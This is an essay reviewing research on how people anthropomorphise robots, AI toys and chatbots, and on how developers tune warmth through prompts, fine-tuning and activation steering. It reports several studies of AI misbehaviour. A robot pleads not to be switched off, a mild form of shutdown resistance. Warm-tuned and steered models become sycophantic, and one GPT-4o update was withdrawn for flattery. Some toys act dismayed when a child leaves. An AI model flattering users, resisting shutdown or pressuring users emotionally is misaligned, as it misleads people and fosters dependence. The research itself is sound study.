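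A voice over a loudspeaker then told each participant that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 participants, Nao objected: "No! Please do not switch me off!" It added that it was scared "that it will not brighten up again". Thirteen of them left it on. Of the 42 participants for whom Nao stayed silent, only one left it on.

A single remark produced this large effect on behaviour, while Nao's chattiness made no significant difference to whether people left it on. But the participants' reasons show that the remark had several effects. Some felt sorry for Nao or didn't want to act against its will. Others were surprised, wondered what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong. If a machine suddenly shouts "No!", a person may well think she is about to break it. To isolate the effect of the robot's expressed fear, an experimenter would need a robot that says "Please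 leave me on, I am still saving data". If that request worked equally well, the expression of fear would have added nothing to the plea's effect.

The hesitation times also suggest surprise. Among people who did switch off the objecting robot, those who had met the chatty version took 6.2 seconds on average, and those who had met the businesslike version took 14.4. If compassion caused the delay, people should have hesitated longer with the friendlier robot. Horstmann and colleagues think the outburst clashed with people's impression of a businesslike machine. Times in the businesslike group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very slow people may account for much of the difference.

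Thirty of the 43 people who heard the plea switched Nao off anyway. People will do worse to a robot if someone in charge tells them to. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which every participant gave a robot what appeared to be the maximum electric shock. The participants felt uncomfortable and showed compassion, but this social response didn't stop them. It also matters who makes the decision. In a study by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), 90 children saw an experimenter put Robovie in a closet despite its objections. The children could disapprove without having to do anything, while Horstmann's students had to decide for themselves whether to switch Nao off.

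### Whether the response lasts

Except for the toddlers with QRIO and the owners of AIBO, the people in these studies spent less than an hour with the robot. Tanaka and colleagues mention a "10-h barrier", a rule of thumb among designers that people typically lose interest in a commercial robot before spending ten hours with it. They argue that QRIO broke this barrier. Its 45 sessions total around 37 hours, and the group stayed interested, but a dozen children shared the sessions and could leave whenever they liked, so it isn't clear that any one child spent ten hours with the robot.

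In other places, children's interest in robots didn't last. When Takayuki Kanda and colleagues put talking robots in a Japanese elementary school for two weeks, the children crowded round them in the first week and largely lost interest in the second. QRIO may have held children's interest longer because the children were younger, because it could do more, or because the researchers changed its behaviour whenever what it was doing wasn't working.

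The best-controlled evidence comes from Paro, a furry white robot seal that moves and makes noises when people stroke it. Care homes use it mostly with people who have dementia. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial with 415 residents of 28 homes in Queensland, Australia. For ten weeks, some residents had three 15-minute sessions a week with Paro, some had the same sessions with Paro's robotic features switched off, and the rest had their usual care.

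The switched-off Paro seal is an excellent control because it has the same face, fur and weight as the working one, so any difference must come from what the working seal does. Over ten weeks, residents talked to the working Paro more and looked at it more. Its movement and responsiveness therefore increased social behaviour, but the three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. Part of Paro's appeal must also be that it is soft to hold, which a much cheaper object could offer.

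Many residents with dementia may not remember their previous session with Paro, the robot seal, so their reactions are a poor guide to whether other people get bored with a robot. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are a better guide. Some told researchers that they played with it for about an hour on a typical day, and a few were still paying for repairs nine years after Sony discontinued it. But these are the owners who kept their interest, and nobody counted the AIBOs that were put away.

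### Toys and characters that use language models

Human operators controlled Nao and, at least partly, QRIO, so those experiments tested how people treat a responsive robot, not what robots of the time could do on their own. A language model can now do much of the operator's work. Companies put these models into plush toys and small robots, and researchers have begun to observe children talking to them.

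*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies published between 2022 and August 2025. Most of the chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT models and had an educational purpose. The children were mainly aged six to twelve, and few studies included younger children, who are the most likely to own a talking teddy bear.

In 20 of the studies, children formed some kind of relationship with the chatbot, as a friend, teacher, playmate or even parent. They asked about its favourite things and whether it was happy, and some tested whether it remembered what they had told it. When the chatbot went silent, children explained that it was tired, hungry, scared or dead. They came up with these needs themselves to explain a fault, whereas Bandai programmed needs into the Tamagotchi.

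Eight studies described what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness". A child would correctly say that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask for its favourite colour. Jayathilake and Ma regard this as a willing suspension of disbelief, not confusion. AIBO owners similarly wrote about both a machine and a mind. Such behaviour is another reason not to infer belief from friendly questions.

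Ten studies used nonhuman characters, including an emu, a penguin, a tree and a lagoon. Children treated these as social partners too, so Jayathilake and Ma conclude that a language model's conversation may be enough by itself to cause this, whatever the character looks like. They warn designers that making a chatbot look like a machine may do less than expected to prevent anthropomorphism.

The warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Many of the characters had cartoon faces, voices or movements that matched their speech, and children are used to talking trees and penguins from picture books, so the evidence doesn't show how children would respond to the same words from a plain grey box. The review also relies on how other researchers described their chatbots and the children's reactions, mostly after one or a few sessions. Its claims about age can also rest on little evidence.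 For example, the finding that only adolescents deliberately abuse chatbots comes from a single study.

Some commercial toys already combine the cues that the older experiments studied separately. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG tested several AI toys and reported that some acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to go. Such a toy has a friendly body and appears to need the child's company, much as a Tamagotchi appears to need care, but it can also answer what she says. In Horstmann's experiment, nearly a third of the students who heard Nao's plea left the robot on, and they were adults who had known it for ten minutes. To measure the effect of the toy's dismay, researchers could give families versions of the same toy with and without that response and record how long children take to put it down at bedtime, in the first week and again after three months.

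## What happens when cues are combined

An AI toy that has a bear's face, answers a child's questions and acts dismayed at bedtime gives her several social cues at once. Experiments on one cue at a time can't show how she will respond to the whole toy. The effects of the cues may add up, but a face may add little to a toy that talks well, and a friendly face on a toy that talks badly may make her less likely to treat it as a social partner. Researchers test these possibilities with factorial experiments, which present each combination of cues to a different group of people.

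### Main effects and interactions

The smallest factorial experiment has two cues and four groups. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used this design to vary their chatbot's presentation (the name, slang and emojis) separately from its manner (the warmth and follow-up questions). The table shows how much more humanlike people found each version than the plainest one, on a five-point scale:

| | Factual manner | Sociable manner |
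| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-like presentation | 0 | +0.18 |
| Humanlike presentation | +0.20 | +0.39 |

A main effect is the difference that a cue makes on average. Humanlike presentation added 0.20 points when the manner was factual and 0.21 when it was sociable, so its main effect is about 0.2. An interaction means that the effect of one cue depends on the other. Its size is the gap between those two differences:

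(0.39 − 0.18) − (0.20 − 0) = 0.01

The combined effect of the two cues was therefore almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. If either cue had been enough, as a face or responsiveness seemed to be for the infants with the furry object, the combined version would have scored about 0.2. If the cues had clashed, it would have scored lower than the version with only the stronger cue.

That result is less certain than it looks, even with 2,400 participants. Given the published margins of error, the true interaction could be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.2, so the data don't rule out that either cue alone would have been nearly enough. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the main effect itself, and an interaction half as large takes about 16 times as many. Few chatbot experiments are big enough to detect such interactions.

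### An avatar, a label and an echo

Go and Sundar (2019), in *Humanizing chatbots*, tested three cues with 141 people from a crowdsourcing site. Participants imagined buying a digital camera for a friend's birthday and used the live chat on a shop's website. The chat agent had either a humanlike avatar or just a speech bubble. A message introduced it as either a chatbot or a person. Its message interactivity was either high or low, which made eight versions.

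Penn State's *Adding human touch to unchatty chatbots may lead to bigger letdown* explains that the high- and low-interactivity agents differed only in that the highly interactive one repeated part of what the customer had written. If a customer wrote that her friend mostly photographs birds, that agent might begin its reply with "For photographing birds", while the other would go straight to the recommendation. ELIZA seemed attentive in large part because it also repeated users' words.

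An agent with only a speech bubble seemed much more like a conversation partner if it repeated people's words, which made up for its lack of a human avatar. When an agent had a human avatar but didn't repeat their words, people were disappointed, and they responded better to an agent with neither cue. Telling people that the agent was human also made them expect more interactivity.

A person typed the replies in every version, so the "chatbot" and "human" agents were equally good at the job and the experiment isolated the effect of the label. But this limits what the experiment shows about real chatbots. Even the "low interactivity" agent was a person who understood the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeating a customer's words would make up for misunderstanding them. Repetition could easily make a misunderstanding worse, since a chatbot that repeats "for photographing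 birds" and then recommends an underwater camera draws attention to its mistake.

The groups were also small, with fewer than 18 people on average. An experiment of this size can reliably detect a main effect of about *d* = 0.5, but the compensation effect is an interaction, which it could reliably detect only if the two differences were nearly a whole standard deviation apart. The effect may well be real, but it is probably smaller than it appeared.

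### The standard that a human face sets

Go and Sundar explain their results by expectation violation. A human face or name leads people to expect human conversation, and they judge what they get against that standard. If a conversation deserves 5 out of 10, a customer who expected a 3 is pleasantly surprised, while one who expected a 7 feels let down.

A simpler explanation is that people dislike cues that don't match. The two accounts lead to different predictions about a chatbot that looks like a machine but chats like a friend. People should respond badly to it if the simpler account is right, because its cues don't match, but well if the expectation account is right, because they didn't expect much from it.

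Tsai and Chuan tested this combination in Taiwan with a chatbot for the energy drink Red Bull. It had either a human name and face or a picture of the product. Its wording was either plain or social, which meant asking people about their day, using their names and sending funny memes. The 168 participants rated its warmth from 1 to 7. (The figures for the product picture are estimates from the published averages.)

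| | Plain wording | Social wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human name and face | 3.09 | 4.46 |
| Product picture | about 5.5 | about 5.3 |

The human face lowered perceived warmth with both kinds of wording, especially when the wording was plain. Pairing the product picture with chatty wording did no harm, despite the mismatch. That version was also the most entertaining, scoring 5.97 for fun, compared with 5.13 for the product picture with plain wording. Tsai and Chuan suggest that people were amused by such sociable talk from an obvious machine. These results favour the expectation account.

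However, the effect of the name and face is suspiciously large. Chatbots with them scored 3.00 for fun and those with the product picture scored 5.53, which implies a *d* of about 2. The product was Red Bull, so people who like the drink may just have preferred a picture of the can to a stranger's face. *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making* does provide some evidence for the mismatch account, because it found that the effect of humanlike design depended on whether the chatbot's cues were consistent with each other.

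Expectations can also come from where people meet a machine. Leonardo Borges built an AI agent called Liv and added it to group chats with his friends. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) describe how one friend asked Liv why it had not reacted to a photo of her baby son, who "already has two little teeth". People expect a member of the group to react to such a photo, but they don't expect it of a search engine. Borges and Gill say the friend was hurt, though she may have been partly joking. Their evidence is two months of Borges's own use and twelve interviews, but they are right that laboratory experiments have mostly varied what appears in the chat window and ignored whether the machine has a phone number or shares a group with someone's friends.

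### Three cues at a time

Some cues seem to work only in combination. *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2021) divides a chatbot's cues into human identity (such as a name), verbal cues (such as small talk) and non-verbal cues (such as emoticons and typing indicators). In its online experiment, non-verbal cues made the chatbot seem less human on their own but more human when combined with verbal or identity cues. Perhaps people see a smiley as a sign of mood when the chatbot also makes small talk, but as decoration when the message is otherwise mechanical.

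*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used similar cues but measured people's behaviour. Its 244 participants, who knew they were working with an AI, labelled 20 images together with a chatbot. The chatbot got the first 12 right and the last eight wrong, then apologised and blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours. It was called either "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002", with a matching picture. It either expressed sadness and frustration or kept to the facts, and it either used emojis or didn't.

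Raters scored every message that participants sent back for how much comfort it offered. The last column shows what each combination would have scored if the effects of the separate cues had added up:

| Chatbot's cues | Comfort score | If effects added up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.24 | |
| Human name and picture | 0.38 | |
| Emotional wording | 0.37 | |
| Emojis | 0.40 | |
| Name, picture and emotional wording | 0.43 | 0.51 |
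| Name, picture and emojis | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Emotional wording and emojis | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| All of them | 0.64 | 0.67 |

These scores are logarithms of a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 0.24 corresponds to about 1.7, which means no comfort at all, and 0.64 to about 4.4, which is roughly "That's okay, don't worry." So people typically said something kind to the most humanlike version but not to the plainest one.

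The effect of all three cues together was close to the sum of their separate effects, while the effects of pairs fell below their sums by varying amounts. With about 30 people in each group, these gaps could be chance, and the interaction between all three cues narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.056). Emojis alone had no negative effect here, unlike in Seeger and colleagues' experiment. But the two experiments measured different things, and someone can comfort a chatbot that sends a sad face or uses emotional wording without finding it any more human. People have more reason to be kind to a chatbot that says it is frustrated than to "AI-Bot-002" reporting a dusty fan.

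In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and rated how humanlike it seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Cue | Rise in rating | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly wording and small talk, against procedural wording | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Photo of a person, against a picture of a computer | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| "David", against a bot number | 0.01 | 0.00 |

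The version with all three human cues scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like version, close to the 0.50 expected from adding the cues' separate effects. But the version with the photo and the name "David" that wrote like a machine scored slightly lower than the version with no human cues. That gap is too small to mean anything alone, but it fits expectation violation and suggests that a human face adds nothing to a chatbot that doesn't talk like a person.

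The two largest experiments produced similar results. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' most humanlike chatbot exceeded the plain one by about *d* = 0.32, and Reani and colleagues' by 0.35. Neither team found a significant effect on trust.

### A body and a voice

In *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) showed 785 people a three-minute video in which a woman planned a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot. It had an ordinary text-to-speech voice, a better AI-generated voice, a real human voice, or a human voice edited to sound robotic. Viewers complained that the edited voice was unclear or unpleasant, so the main analysis leaves it out.

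Voice affected how human Otto seemed much more than body did. Otto seemed more human with the AI-generated or real voice than with the text-to-speech one, whichever body it had. People rated it as slightly more human as a speaker than as a robot. Neither voice nor body affected trust.

The robot did worse, but its disadvantage showed no sign of varying with voice quality (*p* = 0.85 for the interaction). If the disadvantage came from expectation violation, because the robot had a mouth that only lit up when it spoke, it should have been largest with the poorest voice. The participants also only watched a video of the robot, so the experiment leaves out physical presence, the cue that seemed to matter most when Nico asked people to throw books away.

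### What meta-analyses add

In meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments and give more weight to the more precise ones, humanlike design has had a larger effect for robots than for chatbots. Haresamudram and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 78 studies with about 6,000 participants in which humanlike robots had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses, including trust. *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) reports only a small positive effect for text chatbots. Blut and colleagues pooled 108 samples, with 11,053 people, from research on robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. According to Borges and Gill, humanlike design had a moderate effect on whether people intended to use the machine, and it worked more by making the machine seem intelligent and useful than by creating rapport.

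An average can hide a wide spread. If a cue's true effect averaged *d* = 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3 between settings, the effect would be negative in about one setting in six. The spread in this field appears to be considerable, since Klein's results varied between chatbots, and Blut and colleagues' results varied with the type of robot and service. Results also depend on which outcome is measured. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis comparing how people treat machines and each other, found that practical behaviour can be much the same towards both, while social attribution and moral concern are weaker towards machines. A meta-analysis that combines these outcomes will report an average that describes none of them well.

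Publication bias is another worry, because experiments that find nothing are harder to publish. One sign of it is that small experiments report larger effects than big ones, and the experiments described above fit this pattern. With 168 people, Tsai and Chuan found a *d* of about 2 for a name and face. Li and colleagues, with 244, found that emotional wording raised anthropomorphism by about 1.1. Reani and colleagues, with 1,256, found no effect above 0.18 for any single cue. These few studies can't prove bias, and their effects may also differ because a chatbot that says it is miserable is a stronger treatment than one called David. Ferrario and colleagues note that Klein also searched for unpublished experiments. That should reduce the bias, so the small effect in Klein's meta-analysis is probably the safest guide for chatbots.

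The table ranks the cues by how reliably they make a machine seem more human, using the meta-analyses for the likely size of the effects and individual experiments for the order:

| Cue | Reliability | Weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm or emotional wording | Raises ratings fairly consistently | Much less evidence on behaviour |
| Responsiveness | Helps in most experiments, and can make up for a missing face | Few experiments with adults, mostly small |
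| Natural-sounding voice | Usually helps | Few experiments, mostly with recordings |
| Human picture or body | Small or mixed effects | Results depend on the picture and on what it replaces |
| Emojis and typing indicators | Depend on the other cues | Few experiments, which disagree |
| Human name | Little or no effect alone | Few experiments separate it from a picture |

The first two cues could easily swap places. Wording comes first here mainly because researchers have tested it more often, but when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants explained their impressions, they mentioned the flow of conversation far more than warmth. Either way, the order is nearly the reverse of that of Lombard and Xu, who count a face as a primary cue and language as a secondary one. Their ranking may still hold for machines that don't talk.

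### Who responds differently

Seeger and colleagues found that people's general tendency to anthropomorphise greatly affected how human a chatbot seemed to them. Researchers know less about who has this tendency. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country study, men and women rated the chatbot as equally humanlike, and so did heavy and light users of AI. If the response depended mainly on novelty, the light users should have given higher ratings.

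Differences between countries were larger. On a five-point scale, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average of 3.98 for human-likeness, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers formed these two groups after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap, and people in some countries may tick higher numbers on any questionnaire. Culture also doesn't predict the response in an obvious way. The Japanese participants in the later experiment were put off by a chatbot with a human name and slang, even though Japanese temples hold funerals for robot dogs. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may have raised the participants' expectations.

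Human-likeness ratings in the same ten-country study rose with age and then fell. The published equation gives a peak at about age 48, though rounding in the coefficients could move it a few years either way. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't show whether anyone's view changes as they get older.

In 2026 a team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design reported on 140 people aged 60 to 89 who had talked with a chatbot called Ami Chat. Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than 'human'* explains that, among people who felt equally close to Ami Chat, those who found it more human were less inclined to keep using it. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports this link but omits that it held only after the researchers accounted for how close the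 conversation felt. Without that adjustment there may be no negative link at all, because people who feel close to a chatbot probably also tend to find it human.

The team's earlier pilot study, *Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason for caution. It reports coefficients of 1.30 for the quality of the interaction and −0.65 for anthropomorphism, from 32 people. If these are standardised, a value above 1 usually means that the two measures overlap heavily, which can make the sign of the weaker one unreliable. The larger study had the same result, which makes it more credible, but it used the same chatbot and seemingly the same kind of analysis.

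No one in the larger study chose between a humanlike companion and a plainer one either. Participants all met the same companion once: Ami Chat, a cartoon Singaporean woman who spoke in short colloquial phrases. The study also had no younger group, so the preference may not be specific to older people. It supports the narrower claim that older adults wanted a companion that felt genuine and responsive, and that seeming human added nothing to this. That agrees with the experiments on avatars and names.

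Knowing the subject may make people somewhat less likely to trust a chatbot because it seems human. Reani and colleagues found that participants who saw a financial chatbot as more human also trusted it more, but the link was weaker among those who said they knew about investing. The researchers' changes to the chatbot did not affect trust, so trusting people may just be more inclined to see it as human.

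Lonely people anthropomorphise more in general, as Epley and colleagues' theory predicts. Testing whether they also respond more strongly to a particular cue, such as a warm reply, requires an experiment that measures loneliness beforehand and varies the cue, with enough people to detect an interaction between the two. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list lonely people, along with children and older adults, among the groups that researchers still need to test. In the Singapore study, people who were less satisfied with their lives were more interested in using Ami Chat, but they may have wanted the company whatever the chatbot was like.

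## How developers can raise or lower the cues

Ami Chat's designers chose to give it a cartoon woman's face and short colloquial phrases. A developer can change a chatbot's social cues at four points: the interface around the language model, the model's written instructions, its training, and its internal activity while it runs. Changes to the interface are the easiest to make and undo, while changes inside the model affect more of its behaviour, often including parts the developer didn't mean to change.

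### The interface

Suppose a pharmacy wants people to feel comfortable asking its chatbot about their medicines. It can call the chatbot Rosa and add a photo without changing the model or its answers. It can also show the photo to a random half of its customers and see whether they ask more questions. But these controls are crude, because a chatbot either has a name or it doesn't, and in most experiments names and faces had little effect unless the chatbot conversed as well as they led people to expect. The pharmacy can adjust the delay before each reply more finely, to the millisecond, but a longer delay makes customers wait longer.

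Developers can also give a chatbot memory without changing the model. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this as part of a month-long trial with about 2,000 British adults. For half of them, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise each conversation and added the summaries to the chatbot's instructions for the next one. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Yet memory made no significant difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot. It moved them 3 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool, and 4.5 points towards thinking that AI seems conscious.

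Even without memory, the chatbot seemed about 13 points more personalised when its manner was warm than when it was cold. People can apparently mistake a friendly manner for memory, which may be one reason Replika's users put up with its memory lapses.

### Written instructions

A system prompt contains the written instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A pharmacy could write "Be warm and reassuring, but never claim to have feelings", and its chatbot would mostly follow that instruction from the next conversation on. Developers can request almost any behavior in a prompt, but they can't specify an exact amount of it, because a phrase like "fairly warm" has no fixed meaning and two models may respond to it quite differently.

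Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use people's names less often. Some users then complained that ChatGPT had stopped using their names unless they asked it to. In December 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had overcorrected and began rolling out a fix.

Asking for warmth can also change how well a model does its job. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, gave GPT-4o-mini four prompts, ranging from one that avoided emotional language to one that put emotional connection first. Its score on maths problems fell with each step, from 91.5% to 84.6%. Another prompt, which asked for warmth in every reply, had very different effects depending on the model and the task:

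| Model and task | Minimal warmth | Warmth in every reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, factual questions | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical reasoning | 43.4% | 21.7% |

Shi and colleagues suspect that Llama did better at arithmetic with the kind prompt because the prompt's detail, rather than its kindness, happened to help the model reason. A prompt that asked for warmth only when the user's message was emotional did much less damage to accuracy. With it, GPT-4o-mini's maths score stayed within about a point of the baseline, and its score on factual questions was higher than with any other prompt.

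Users can also persuade a model to depart from its instructions. Kirk and colleagues simulated people who said things like "act more like a tool" halfway through a conversation. Prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of how strongly the model sought a relationship. This is probably good for the pharmacy, since a customer who dislikes chattiness can ask for less of it. It is a nuisance for experimenters, because participants can move themselves into a different condition.

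### Training on examples and ratings

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations with the kind of replies they want and adjust the parameters to make such replies more likely. They can choose the style of every example but can't control what else the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. If the raters like compliments, the model will learn to give them.

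In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which had probably weakened its existing checks on sycophancy.

Warmth may also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on the results. They then tested the models on questions with checkable answers, about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed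 sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions were between 4.9 and 8.6, so the larger figures can't be typical.)

Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length barely reduced the gap in error rates. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

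Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth causes the damage. They fine-tuned three small models on about 15,900 conversations, with either the original replies or warmer ones, and found that training on the original replies did at least as much harm overall. Llama's maths score, for example, fell by 14 points after training on the original replies and rose by 2 after training on the warmer ones. They conclude that the damage comes mainly from training a model on casual chat and then testing it on exam questions.

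Both teams may be right about their own models. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations as the other team, and only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Models that small probably forget more than larger ones during any fine-tuning. In the other study, only the smallest model got worse at a broad test of knowledge.

Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments does count against warmth. When the training examples resembled the tests, the models mostly stayed accurate. But all three models trained to be warm about everything scored 9 to 23 points lower than the originals on an honesty test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. They also scored lower than models trained to match their tone to the subject. Warmth therefore seems to do some harm, at least when it is indiscriminate, but nobody yet knows how much it would do in a commercial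 model.

### Activation steering

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it revises in layer after layer before it chooses the next word. Activation steering changes the list at one layer while the model runs and leaves the parameters alone:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list before the change and h' is the list after it. The direction v stands for a behaviour such as warmth, and α is the strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the usual way to find v. A developer runs the model on one set of prompts that express the behaviour and another that express its opposite, averages the lists for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first.

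Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the warm prompts average (3, 1) and the cold ones average (1, 2), the difference v is (2, −1). If a new message gives h = (2, 2), adding αv with α at 0.5 changes the list to (3, 1.5), which should make the reply warmer. Changing α to −0.5 gives (1, 2.5) instead, which should make it colder.

Steering therefore has an adjustable strength, α, which prompting lacks, but developers can set it too high. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified model, and then checked on eleven language models, that most words become more likely as α rises and then less likely again. Words unrelated to the target behaviour peak first. After that comes a useful range where the model favours the target and still has plenty of other words to choose from, but at very high strengths it can have only a few likely words left. The best strength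 also varies with the prompt, so a setting that suits a question about opening hours might be wrong for a message about a bereavement.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated the search for directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, and produces what they call a persona vector. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a similar method. Its researchers asked a model the same 20 questions under two system prompts, one encouraging a trait and the other encouraging its opposite, and compared the activations at a layer about halfway through the model. A developer can also use a persona vector to check whether fine-tuning has shifted the activations toward flattery. If it has, subtracting some of the vector should reverse the shift.

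Developers can control how strongly they steer a model much better than they can control which behaviours the steering changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*) steered three small models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. Steering in random directions of the same kind changed almost nothing, so the side effects weren't just a result of disturbing the model.

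Some side effects of steering were hard to predict. Steering one model to be more thorough made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. The most common side effect was a shift between elaborate and terse replies. An experimenter who steers for warmth may therefore also get longer answers, and would need to check that people aren't responding to the length.

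### A month with a steered chatbot

Kirk and colleagues used steering to raise the strength of a cue in steps and measure how people's responses changed, which produced a dose-response curve. The cue was "relationship-seeking", which included humour, self-disclosure, claims to have emotions and experiences, and shows of interest in the user.

Instead of finding v by subtraction, they trained it on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied it to Llama 3.1 70B at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, with no significant loss of coherence.

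The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 adults, chosen to resemble the British population, to one of the five strengths. They talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their emotional lives or government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

The table compares the two strengths above zero with the two below it, in points out of 100:

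| What people reported | Warm versions against cold ones |
| --- | --- |
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| It was likeable | +5.4 |
| It was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| It understood them | +10.3 |
| They were sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| It was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

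For most of these feelings, the curve rose from the cold versions to a peak at 0.5 and was lower at 1. The study tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the strongest version put people off with excessive emotion and stories about experiences it couldn't have had. Belief that AI really is conscious instead rose in roughly a straight line. Compared with a setting of 0.5, full strength may therefore please people less but leave them more convinced that AI is conscious.

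Stronger steering also made the model agree with people more readily. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of strengths. Some of the warm versions' appeal may have come from this agreement, but that can't explain why people liked the strongest version less, since it was also the most agreeable.

The warm versions' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people grew to like the cold versions. Companies that train models on ratings of single conversations will miss this change. Over the same four weeks, people became sadder about each week's conversations ending, especially with the warm versions.

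Kirk and colleagues suggest that wanting the chatbot more while liking it less may be a sign of dependence. By their classification, 23% of people showed this pattern, and the warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people.

"Dependence" is a strong word for what the trial measured. It measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and scores rose mainly in the last week, as the trial was ending. Participants were also about to lose a paid task, but everyone got the same pay, so that can't explain the difference between the warm and cold versions.

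For the one measure of behaviour, people could spend a little extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also common with the coldest version, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

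### Settings in commercial chatbots

ChatGPT users can adjust some of these cues themselves. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. The warmth options are "More", "Default" and "Less". OpenAI added the settings in December 2025, when some people were complaining about the tone of the new GPT-5.2 model, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

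Users can also choose a personality, but OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override it. The settings were still available in October 2026, when Komando (2026) wrote in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that most people had never opened them. If so, the default matters far more than the settings. In June 2026, OpenAI made its default model more conversational, as Mirchandani (2026) reports in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*.

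Companies such as Replika and Character.AI go further and design characters for friendship or romance. But general-purpose chatbots probably reach more people who want company. A third of participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through products like ChatGPT. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of 0.28, not far below the strength participants found most appealing.

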